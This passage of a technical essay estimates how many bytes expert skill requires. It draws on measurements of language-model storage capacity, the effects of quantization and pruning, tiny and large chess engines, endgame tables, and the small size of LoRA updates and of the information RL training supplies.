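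On the other hand, parameters that take part in calculations may store information inefficiently. A chess network has to detect attacks and compare moves, and a layout that makes those calculations fast might use many parameters for each bit of knowledge, so its c could be well below 2. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorized passages until they were full, then memorized less as they learned general patterns. The researchers measured how much memorization fell, but not how many bits the general patterns took up.

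A cautious estimator could try both c = 2 and c = 0.2 bits per parameter. Landauer's rate gives 7.2 × 10^7 bits for 10,000 hours of practice, which would take 36 million parameters at c = 2 and 360 million at c = 0.2. Stored at 8 bits each, these parameters take 36 MB and 360 MB. The value 0.2 is a guess, chosen to show how much the answer depends on c.

### Rounding the parameters

Training usually produces parameters with 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization replaces them with shorter numbers. A simple 4-bit scheme makes a list of 16 evenly spaced values that cover the range of a group of parameters, then stores each parameter as the position of the nearest value in the list. It also stores the list's scale once for the whole group. An 8-bit scheme works the same way with 256 values, so its rounding errors are much smaller.

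Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained 16-bit models with GPTQ, a method that uses sample data to reduce rounding error. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, even in models that were already storing as much as they could. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%. They did not test 8 or 4 bits.

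| Storage precision (b) | Data | Bits held per parameter (c) | File size divided by information (b / c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Random strings | 3.83 | 8.4 |
| 16 | Random strings | 3.51 | 4.6 |
| 16 | Biographies | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | Biographies | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Biographies | 0.7 | 5.7 |

Above 8 bits, c hardly depends on b, so extra precision mostly makes the file larger. Below 8 bits, c can fall faster than b. Combining c from a 16-bit model with b from a 4-bit one underestimates the file size. In the biography experiments, it would give b/c = 4 / 2 = 2 instead of 5.7.

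Ordinary tests may not detect knowledge lost through compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. It suggests that models store rarely seen knowledge with little redundancy, which would make it easier to damage. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that a compressed model has kept an expert's less common knowledge.

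### Training at low precision

Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that good 4-bit models would need to be trained with rounded parameters so that they could adapt to the rounding errors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this in *Linger and Lose* (2026), using the same kind of biographies. They trained models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters at several precisions, including ternary, in which each parameter is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Choosing among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

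The table shows how much each model stored as a share of what a 16-bit model of the same size stored. The last column gives the file size needed to store the same information as the 16-bit model, calculated from the results at 25 million parameters.

| Precision | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million | Relative file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% | 0.54 |
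| 4 bits | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 3 bits | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% | 1.10 |

At 25 million parameters, the ternary model uses a tenth as many bits per parameter as the 16-bit one but holds only 9% as much information, so it doesn't reduce the storage needed for a given amount of information. The 4-bit models did better than those that Allen-Zhu and Li rounded after training, at least up to 25 million parameters. Paudel and Sheshappanavar write that 8-bit models keep over 90% of their capacity, but their largest 8-bit model kept only 75%.

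The last column is approximate because it doesn't account for the 4 bits per parameter used by the embedding table and output layer in all the low-precision models.

Common measures of performance showed much less damage. The 25-million-parameter ternary model stored one-eleventh as much knowledge as the 16-bit one, but its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was only 1.6 times higher. Studies that judge low-precision models by perplexity alone can miss most of the lost knowledge.

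#### Why the ternary models lost so much

Restricting each parameter to three possible values need not limit a model this severely. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured capacity throughout training and found that the larger ternary models learned many facts, then lost most of them. The cause was the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made at each training step, which is normally lowered gradually. When the researchers held a 25-million-parameter model at learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002, it collapsed within a few hundred exposures, and returning to a higher rate for 250 exposures did not restore the knowledge.

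They traced the collapse to the output layer and to one item, the month of birth, which the ternary models never learned to predict and whose weights kept growing. Making the item predictable prevented the collapse. Keeping the learning rate high until the last 10% of training also helped, raising ternary capacity 2.7-fold at 25 million parameters and 4.3-fold at 50 million. Both models then held about a quarter as much information as their 16-bit counterparts. For the smaller model, the file size needed to hold a given amount of information fell from 1.10 times that of the 16-bit model to about 0.41 times.

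The damage also depended on how full the model was. In the main experiments, the data contained 2.25 bits per parameter, more than the models could hold. With about a third as many people to learn about, the 25-million-parameter ternary model kept 49% of the 16-bit model's knowledge instead of 9%. This may be one reason many practical models tolerate low precision. If a model holds much less than it could, rounding may destroy only unused capacity.

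Ternary models remain attractive for chips with only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that they can take up to 20 times less storage than 32-bit models, but that how the two compare at such small sizes is poorly understood. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) separates the knowledge a model keeps after ternary compression from its ability to learn a new task. A model that has lost much of its general knowledge might still be a good starting point for a specialist model.

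### A model with 7 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 2 bits per parameter. Those bits alone would take up 1.75 GB. The model file takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 7 GB at 8 bits.

Rounding the model to 4 bits would shrink the file to 3.5 GB, but the model would hold only 7 billion × 0.7 = 4.9 billion bits. To keep all 14 billion bits at 0.7 bits per parameter, a designer would need 20 billion parameters and a 10 GB file, which is larger than the 7 GB file of the 8-bit model.

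| Precision | Bits held per parameter | Parameters needed for 14 billion bits | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 7 billion | 14 GB |
| 8 bits | 2 | 7 billion | 7 GB |
| 4 bits, rounded after training | 0.7 | 20 billion | 10 GB |
| 4 bits in training | 1.16 | 12 billion | 6 GB |
| Ternary in training, with the improved schedule | 0.5 | 28 billion | 5.5 GB |

The last two rows apply Paudel and Sheshappanavar's percentages for 25 million parameters to a 16-bit capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which is a long extrapolation. If the result for 50 million parameters applied instead, the model trained at 4 bits would need a file of about 11 GB. It is therefore uncertain whether training at 4 bits beats 8 bits for a full model of this size, and the possible saving is small compared with the uncertainty in I.

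Allen-Zhu and Li also believe, but have not measured, that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these contain about 20 billion words, which works out to less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Storing the text word for word would take about 120 billion bits at 1 bit per character, so a model that holds 14 billion bits could not do it. An estimate for a lawyer who must know what the statutes mean could therefore use a much smaller I than one for a lawyer who must recite them.

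### Pruning

Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. The file must then record which parameters remain. If a tenth remain, in random positions, this record takes about 0.47 bits per original parameter. The remaining parameters take another 1.6 bits per original parameter at 16-bit precision, for a total of about 2.1 bits. Deleting 90% of the parameters therefore shrinks the file almost 8-fold instead of 10-fold. At 4-bit precision, the record takes up more space than the remaining parameters, and the file shrinks less than 5-fold. Deleting whole blocks or layers avoids most of this overhead but gives less choice about what to remove.

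Shuvaev and colleagues noted that researchers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but this can't be true of a network that already stores as much information as it can. Suppose a model with 8-bit parameters stores 2 bits of information per parameter. After 90% of the parameters are deleted, the remaining ones hold at most 0.8 bits per original parameter, and the record of their positions holds at most another 0.47. The total is at most 1.27 bits, so at least a third of the information must be lost. In practice the loss would be much larger, because parameters never use all their bits to store knowledge.

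Allen-Zhu and Li also report, without giving data, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model often made much more than that layer's share of the knowledge unrecoverable. A model with 12 layers, for example, could lose much more than a twelfth of its knowledge.

Successful pruning implies that a network was larger than its task required. Calculating the number of parameters as I / c already assumes a network with no spare room, so the result should not also be divided by ten for pruning.

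### Entropy coding

Entropy coding compresses the parameters losslessly by giving common values shorter codes, so the model's performance doesn't change. Running the model then requires either extra computation to decode the parameters before each use or enough memory to keep them decoded.

At the 10.6 bits per weight that *ZipServ* found in 16-bit language models, a 7-billion-parameter model's file would shrink modestly, from 14 GB to about 9.3 GB. Rounding the weights to 8 bits saves more space, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments the models lost almost no knowledge.

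Entropy coding can also shrink a file after quantization. If the parameters follow a bell curve and 16 evenly spaced values cover three standard deviations on each side, values near the middle are much more common than those at the ends. The entropy is then about 3.4 bits per parameter, so a good code could make a 4-bit file about 15% smaller. A byte can hold five ternary parameters, because they have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 possible values. That is 1.6 bits per parameter, close to the minimum of 1.58 when all three values are equally common.

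Entropy coding lowers b in the formula but does not change c. Pruning and quantization can change both, so anyone who uses them needs a value of c measured on the compressed model.

### Networks that are mostly empty

The measurements of c come from networks that store as much as they can. A network trained on a simple task may hold far less. Bernstein and Yue found a way to calculate how much it holds without listing all possible weight settings.

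The measure log N − log K equals log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that randomly set weights label every training example correctly. If a sender and a receiver share a random number generator, the sender can try random settings of the weights until one labels every example correctly, then transmit only the number of that attempt. In over 99.9% of cases, that number takes at most 10 bits more than log₂(1/p).

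For real tasks, p is much too small to find by trial and error. Bernstein and Yue instead use the fact that when an infinitely wide network has random weights, its outputs for a set of examples follow a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The correlations between outputs depend only on the network's design and the examples. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no", p is the probability that every output has the right sign. They derived a formula for p whose value a computer can estimate by sampling.

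Two extreme cases show what the answer depends on:

- If the network treats every example as unrelated to the others, each label is a separate coin flip. The probability of getting n labels right is 1/2^n, and the information content is n bits.
- If the network always gives the same answer to examples of the same class and the opposite answer to those of the other class, a random setting has a one-in-two chance of being right about all of them. The information content is 1 bit, however many examples there are.

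Neither case depends on the number of weights. A seven-layer network for small images with 1,000 units per layer has about 5.8 million weights and takes up 11.6 MB at 16 bits each. Memorizing 1,000 unrelated yes/no labels would require it to store only about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

Bernstein and Yue tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Telling zeros from ones required the least information for a given number of examples. Telling odd digits from even ones required more, and memorizing random labels required the most. The result also gives a limit on how often a network will be wrong about new examples. If I is the information content in natural units (bits × 0.693) and n is the number of training examples, then for all but a fraction δ of training sets the average error rate is at most

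**(I + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)**

With 10,000 examples, 1,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the formula limits the error rate to about 7%. In the experiments, real networks had error rates well below the limit, but errors did become rarer with more examples, as the formula predicted.

For a task with yes/no answers, the number of labels gives a quick check on an estimate. Suppose a network learns to sort a million X-rays into normal and abnormal. If it treated all the images as unrelated, fitting the labels would take about a million bits, or 125 KB, and any useful similarity between images of the same class would reduce this. An estimate of several gigabytes for that narrow skill would need another justification, such as faster calculation. The check doesn't apply directly to a language model, which learns from every word of a document rather than from a single label.

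The small figure is also of little use for building a file. The receiver would have to generate around 2^1000 random settings to recover a network from a 1,000-bit attempt number, which no computer could do.

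## Evidence from chess and other games

Games allow a more direct check than memory tests, synapse counts or capacity measurements, because rating lists score a program's skill and anyone can look up the size of its files. Chess has the best data. Strong chess programs range from 4 kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes, and the larger ones are not always stronger.

### Ratings and pools

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should on average score this share of the points:

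**1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Since only rating differences matter, a rating means little outside the pool of opponents that produced it. CCRL, a group that tests chess programs against each other, keeps separate lists for different starting positions and time limits. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Pohl (2026) calls the ratings on his own list "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings stopped being realistic human ratings once programs became superhuman.

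Ratings from Lichess, a website where people and programs both play, have a similar problem. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, programs punish its occasional blunders more reliably, and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

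*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists that Lichess rating of 2895 next to CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, a program that relies on a large neural network. Lichess and CCRL ratings are on different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

The link between program ratings and human ratings is indirect too. CCRL (2026) rates Deep Junior Yokohama, a 2013 program, at 2886 in its May 2026 blitz list. In 2003, an earlier version drew a six-game match with Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player. A program rated well above 2886 on this list is therefore probably at least as strong as the best humans, although the Kasparov match had much slower games and different hardware.

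### Chess in 4 kilobytes

The Top Chess Engine Championship holds a side event for programs of at most 4,096 bytes. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports that the entrants play above grandmaster level. 4ku and ice4 are two of the best. The claim is plausible for the leading entrants, since CCRL's blitz list gives 4ku 5.1 a rating of 3059, 173 points above Deep Junior Yokohama.

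The chess program 4ku takes up 4 kilobytes, about one seventy-fifth of the 310 KB estimated earlier for a chess master's chunks. It can be this small because it works out most of what it needs during the game. Such a program contains the rules, a short formula that scores a position by its pieces and their squares, and a search procedure. The search tries sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best replies.

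With 30 legal moves per position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) would lead to 30^6, or 729 million, final positions. Alpha-beta search skips most of them. If the program has found a move that keeps the game even, and then finds that one reply to a second move would win the program's queen, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies. If the program always tries the best moves first, it needs to score only 30^3 + 30^3 − 1 = 53,999 final positions.

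Programs that fit the same size limit can differ greatly in strength. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* reports that in one edition of the event, ice4 scored 43.5 points out of 48 and the last-placed program scored 3.5. Masaitis's *4ku* gives the first version of 4ku a CCRL blitz rating of about 2600. Later versions gained about 460 points without exceeding 4,096 bytes. The length of a known program is therefore only an upper bound on the bytes needed for a given rating. In 2022, someone might have wrongly concluded that a rating of 3000 took more than 4 KB.

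These programs can lack basic skills. A commenter in the forum thread *4ku 3.0* (2023) describes a game from the final between 4ku and ice4, which ice4 won by a single point. 4ku had a king, queen and rook against a lone king, a position any club player could win, but it gave away the rook and then failed to checkmate, so the game was drawn. An overall rating can therefore hide a failure at a basic skill, and this version of 4ku would not count as an expert under a standard that included basic endgames.

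Some of the 4-kilobyte programs also rely on software that isn't counted in their size. The small version of kz04px's *4ku* consists of compressed source code and a script that compiles it each time the program starts, using a compiler far larger than 4 KB. However, Masaitis's *4k.c* describes a chess program of at most 4,096 bytes that runs without a compiler or external libraries.

Even smaller programs exist, but they play much worse. ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* describes 1K ZX Chess, which had 672 bytes of code and ran on the Sinclair ZX81 home computer. The forum post *Show HN* announces a 2-kilobyte program that plays by simplified rules, and its author rates it at about 1200, the level of a casual player.

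### Stockfish's network

Stockfish leads most rating lists. It uses alpha-beta search like the small programs, but since 2020 it has scored positions with a neural network, a design that uses more storage to gain speed.

The first version of the network stored a row of 256 numbers for each combination of the square of the player's king and the type and square of another piece. Its 64 × 641 = 41,024 rows held about 10.5 million parameters, which took up 21 MB at 16 bits each. To score a position, the network added up the rows for the pieces on the board, once from each player's point of view, and passed the totals through small layers with about 17,000 more parameters.

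When a piece moves, the program only has to subtract the row for its old square and add the row for its new one, though it must recalculate more if a king moves. Scoring a new position therefore takes roughly 36,000 arithmetic operations and leaves most of the network's over 10 million parameters unused.

Later networks are larger. Those in Stockfish 17.1 take up roughly 75 MB, about 18,000 times the size of 4ku. Stockfish 17.1 is 733 points ahead of 4ku on CCRL's blitz list, but it ran on eight processors. A fairer comparison comes from CEGT, another group that tests chess programs. On one of its lists, Schüle (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3612 and Schüle (2025) rates ice4 at 3036, both on one processor. With that 576-point lead, Stockfish should score about 96% against ice4. The network accounts for only part of the lead, because Stockfish's search is also much more refined.

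More bytes do not always help. The Stockfish project reports that in version 19 it removed redundant inputs from the main network, which made the program smaller, and dropped a second network. Together with other changes, this made version 19 up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network can play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They then trained networks of 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the program runs the network once on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

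The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. The network also could not have memorized all the estimates it was trained on. Ruoss and colleagues sorted them into 128 levels, so each estimate takes 7 bits and the full set takes 13.4 GB uncompressed. At 2 bits per parameter, the network can hold only about 68 MB.

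The description "without search" needs two qualifications. First, the network learned from a program that searches, so producing its parameters took a good deal of search. Second, the network had trouble finishing won games because it rated several winning moves as equally good and switched between plans. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played the move Stockfish preferred, so a strict count of its bytes would include Stockfish.

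Other searchless networks have since done better. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Chessformer networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) are stronger at a similar size and need less computation, thanks to chess-specific adaptations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied BT4, a later 15-layer network from the Leela project. It won all five games against a human rated above 2100, choosing each move in a single pass. With search, it is close to the top. On one of the September CCRL lists, Leela with a BT4 network has 4080 points and Stockfish 18 has 4093.

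Not every chess network is strong. The one in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reached a Lichess blitz rating of 1493, slightly above the average player, though only 13% of its blitz games were against people.

### Size, computation and rating

The table compares programs within three pools. Network sizes are calculated at 16 bits per parameter, except for Stockfish, and don't include the code that runs the network.

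| Program | Size | Computation per move | Rating | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4ku 5.1 | 4 KB | about 3 seconds, one processor | 3059 | CCRL Blitz |
| Stockfish 17.1 | about 75 MB | about 3 seconds, eight processors | 3792 | CCRL Blitz |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 18 MB | 4 × 10^10 operations | 2025 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 540 MB | 1.3 × 10^12 operations | 2299 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
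| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 55 MB | 10^11 operations | 1992 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
| AlphaZero with search | 55 MB | 1.4 × 10^12 operations | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
| KataGo (Go), 73 million parameters | 146 MB | 5 × 10^10 operations for each position examined | about 14,000 | KataGo's own networks |

The operation counts are rough estimates based on the networks' designs. The transformers use each parameter once for each of 79 input symbols and evaluate about 30 legal moves. AlphaZero's network uses most of its parameters once for each of the 64 squares, and its search examines 400 positions. The times for 4ku and Stockfish are based on an assumed game length of 60 moves and CCRL's limit of two minutes plus one second per move.

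A rating means little outside the pool of players it was calculated from. The leading Go program KataGo, for example, has a rating of about 14,000, which comes from games between successive versions of its own networks and has no connection to any chess rating.

In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, increasing the transformer from 9 million to 270 million parameters raised its rating by 274 points. Letting AlphaZero examine 400 positions instead of about 30 raised its rating by 478 points without enlarging its network. AlphaZero with search is estimated to do about as much computation per move as the largest transformer with a file a tenth of the size, and its rating is 171 points higher. But AlphaZero also differs from the transformer in that it trained on games against itself and sees the history of each game.

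No direct comparison between 4ku and the transformers exists, but they can be roughly compared by their rating gaps to Stockfish. The 540 MB transformer was 636 points below Stockfish 16 in the tournament, while the 4-kilobyte ice4 is 576 points below Stockfish 18 on the CEGT list. These gaps were measured against different versions of Stockfish at different time limits, and rating gaps can also differ between pools of players. Still, they provide no evidence that the transformer's much larger file makes it a stronger player.

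The transformer is also slow. Choosing one move takes it as much computation as scoring about 35 million positions with Stockfish's 2020 network, not counting the other work of searching. Ruoss and colleagues say their models are impractically slow and would do badly in computer tournaments with limited computation.

A general language model can take up far more space than a chess model and still play worse. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs, compared with 2054 for the 9-million-parameter transformer. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but it is certainly many times larger, and most of its parameters are unrelated to chess.

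### Endgame tables

A chess program can exchange bytes for computation, but neither extreme is practical. The short program mentioned earlier, which plays perfect chess by exhaustive search, would fit into 4 KB but could never finish its search. A table of the right result for every position would need almost no computation during a game, but it could never be built, because the computer scientist John Tromp estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions.

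For positions with few pieces, such tables do exist. Programmers generate them by working backwards:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player who is to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

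The most widely used tables, called Syzygy, cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven, and the files take up 18.4 TB. Each additional piece makes the tables more than a hundred times larger.

That is about 0.35 bits per position, compared with the 1.58 bits needed to distinguish three equally likely results. The tables compress well because similar positions usually have the same result. In checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues stored the results of 39 trillion positions in 237 GB, or about 0.05 bits per position. At 0.35 bits per position, a table of all legal chess positions would take about 2 × 10^43 bytes.

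Several tables cover the same positions at very different sizes:

| Table | What it records | Up to five pieces | Up to seven pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nalimov | moves until checkmate | 7.05 GB | none |
| Gaviota | moves until checkmate | 6.5 GB | none |
| Lomonosov | moves until checkmate | not a separate release | 140 TB |
| Syzygy | the result, and moves until the next capture or pawn move | 0.94 GB | 18.4 TB |

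Nalimov and Gaviota, in the first two rows, record the same facts, so Gaviota's saving of about 8% comes from its encoding alone. Syzygy takes up about a seventh of the space of either, mainly because it counts moves until the next capture or pawn move instead of until checkmate, which gives smaller, more repetitive numbers. Syzygy also leaves out some values that a program can recover by trying out the possible captures. A player who follows either kind of table will never turn a win into a draw, but one who follows Syzygy may take longer to checkmate.

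A program of well under a megabyte can generate all these files, given enough time and memory. An estimator could therefore put the size of perfect seven-piece play at 140 TB, 18.4 TB or less than a megabyte. A player who has to move within a minute can't rely on the small program, because generating the files takes too long. A modern chess program with good search gains only a few rating points from having the full files.

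Endgame tables can also contribute to a program's rating, which is easy to overlook. CCRL's blitz tests allow programs to use tables for positions with up to six pieces, which take up about 150 GB in the Syzygy format. A program that uses them has access to about 2,000 times as much data as Stockfish 17.1's networks contain.

A byte count for a game skill means little without the computation allowed per decision. An estimate of 4 KB for grandmaster chess, for example, is incomplete without the condition that the program gets three seconds of search per move on a desktop processor. The estimate would be megabytes for a program that must choose after examining only 30 positions, as a human might.

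### Christiano's remark about insect brains

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*) that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain", although people once thought chess and Go made full use of human intelligence. He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that no one knows how much better. In his view, something as smart as a crow but designed for science might outperform people at it.

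In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he believes that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess with search, while a honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. By these figures, the chess network needs much less storage than the bee's brain, and the chess engine 4ku needs far less still.

The comparison is less clear for computation. Byrnes's post cites an estimate that each synapse in the human brain transmits between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. At that rate, a bee's billion synapses would transmit 10^8 to 10^9 signals per second. If each signal is equivalent to one multiplication and one addition, a bee's brain would need between 12 minutes and 2 hours to do as much computation as AlphaZero does in its 400-position search for a single move.

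Conventional programs need far less computation. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a mobile phone and won a tournament against human players with a grandmaster-level performance, searching fewer than 20,000 positions per second. The phone's processor ran at 528 MHz, or about 5 × 10^8 clock cycles per second, which is within the range estimated for the bee. Christiano's remark is therefore reasonable as a claim about what an efficient chess program needs, but "very much smaller" is doubtful if the brain's speed counts as well as its storage.

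### How far the lesson carries over

Chess is a good reason to distrust intuitions about which skills need a large brain. People find chess hard because they can examine only a few positions per second, so a master must compensate with stored knowledge. By contrast, the Stockfish project says that Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on high-end hardware.

This approach requires rules that let a program predict what will happen next. The rules of chess are short and determine the result of any move exactly. No similarly short rules predict how a patient will respond to a drug, and a doctor cannot try a million treatments before choosing one. A program that can't compute an answer has to store it or look it up.

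Byrnes makes a related point about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that a superintelligence could probably design a human-level AI for a 286, a 1982 computer chip that can address only 16 MB of memory. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB to hold enough knowledge, and that the chip would be too slow to recompute the rest when needed. This is a hunch, but it raises the right question, which is how much of an expert's knowledge a program can derive in the time available.

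Exact scoring also helps programmers find small programs. 4ku's developers had versions 2.0 and 3.0 play each other and measured version 3.0 as 167.3 points stronger, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Programmers can use tests like this to decide whether each byte is worth keeping. A hospital can't run thousands of trials to test whether a diagnostic program needs a particular rule, so a small program for diagnosis might exist but would be much harder to find.

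The 4 KB figure does not carry over to Go. Before neural networks, the best Go programs reached only a strong amateur level, even on fast computers, because no one had found a short formula that scores Go positions well. The first superhuman Go programs used networks with millions of parameters. Smaller programs may be possible, but Go shows that a tiny expert program requires a simple way to judge unfinished positions, in addition to closed rules and fast simulation.

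Even in Go, a program with a high rating may lack some of what an expert knows. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by tricking it into losing large groups of stones, although ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. Human experts can learn to use the same trick. KataGo's rating didn't reflect this weakness because such positions almost never arose in the games used to calculate it.

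Some other skills share the features that make chess skill compact. A program can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, and an engineer can simulate an electronic circuit with little computation. For these skills, search may replace a lot of stored knowledge if the program has a good way to choose what to try.

Most professions mix both kinds of skill, so an estimator should separate them. A pharmacist adjusts a dose for a patient's weight with a formula that takes a few bytes to store, but knowing which drugs interact can take far more. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, so recording whether each pair interacts takes at most 499,500 bits, or about 62 KB. Known chemical patterns might shrink that list, but extra computing time can't replace the facts that don't follow from those patterns.

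## How small an update can add a skill to a trained model

Developers who want a language model to do something new usually start from a base model and train it a little further. The resulting update can be tiny. In one experiment, a 26-byte update raised a model's scores on mathematics problems. That figure counts only what was added to the base model, though people can easily mistake it for the size of the whole skill.

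### Low-rank updates

Ordinary further training adjusts every parameter, so the update is as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and adds a correction to each grid of weights, or matrix:

**W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A**

Here W is the original matrix and α is a fixed scale. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million entries, A is an r × 4,096 matrix, and B is a 4,096 × r matrix. Training adjusts only A and B, which together have 8,192 × r entries. At r = 1, that is about 0.05% of the number in W.

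The number r is the rank of the update. A combines the layer's inputs into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into changes to the outputs. A rank-1 update therefore responds to a single combination of inputs and shifts the outputs along one line, by varying amounts.

A rank-1 update to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 6 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. A rank-256 update has about 700 million parameters and takes up 1.4 GB.

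### When a small update matches full training

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested whether such updates work as well as full training. It compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full training and searched for the best learning rate in each case.

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example texts one token at a time. On two large collections of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank updates learned as quickly as full training. Lower-rank updates kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. They kept learning, but more slowly, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity.

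In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program marks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In RL, even rank 1 matched full training on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B because the Qwen models had already trained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. A larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems gave the same result.

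Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally.

### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines Lab had expected small updates to suffice for RL because each episode provides so little information to learn. An episode is one attempt at a problem, ending in a reward. After each episode, the usual RL methods for language models take the parameter change that would make the attempt more likely and multiply it by how much better or worse the attempt scored than the average. The parameter change depends only on the model and its attempt, so all the information about the right answer comes from the score. If the reward is simply pass or fail, that is at most about one bit per episode.

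A pass/fail result often supplies less than 1 bit of information. If the model passes with probability p, the result supplies −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0 if the model always fails.

The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 episodes. Each episode supplied at most one bit, so training supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. The rank-1 update had almost ten times that many parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could hold about 19 times as much information as training supplied.

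The 40 KB also limits the description length of the trained model. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the base model, the problems, the training program and its random seed. If Alice sends Bob the 320,000 results, he can repeat the training and get exactly the same parameters, whether the training changed 3 million of them or all 8 billion. Alice could instead send the answer key, which is all Bob needs to work out the results himself. If each of the 10,000 answers takes 10 bits, the key takes 12.5 KB.

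Supervised training can supply much more information. Typical text has a loss of about 1 bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 500 tokens each could supply 5 million bits, or 625 KB. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this is the amount needed to memorize the solutions, and that learning the general method should take less. The company also warns that the one-bit limit may apply only to RL methods of this kind. A method that also learned to predict what happens during an episode could extract more.

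### Ord's comparison

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares pre-training and RL by how much information each supplies per token. Picking one of GPT-4's roughly 100,000 possible tokens takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and knowing the preceding text reduces it further, to about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

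An RL episode on a hard problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens before the model gets a pass or fail grade, so it supplies less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long tasks such as software engineering, Ord guesses that an episode takes a million tokens, which would supply less than a millionth of a bit per token.

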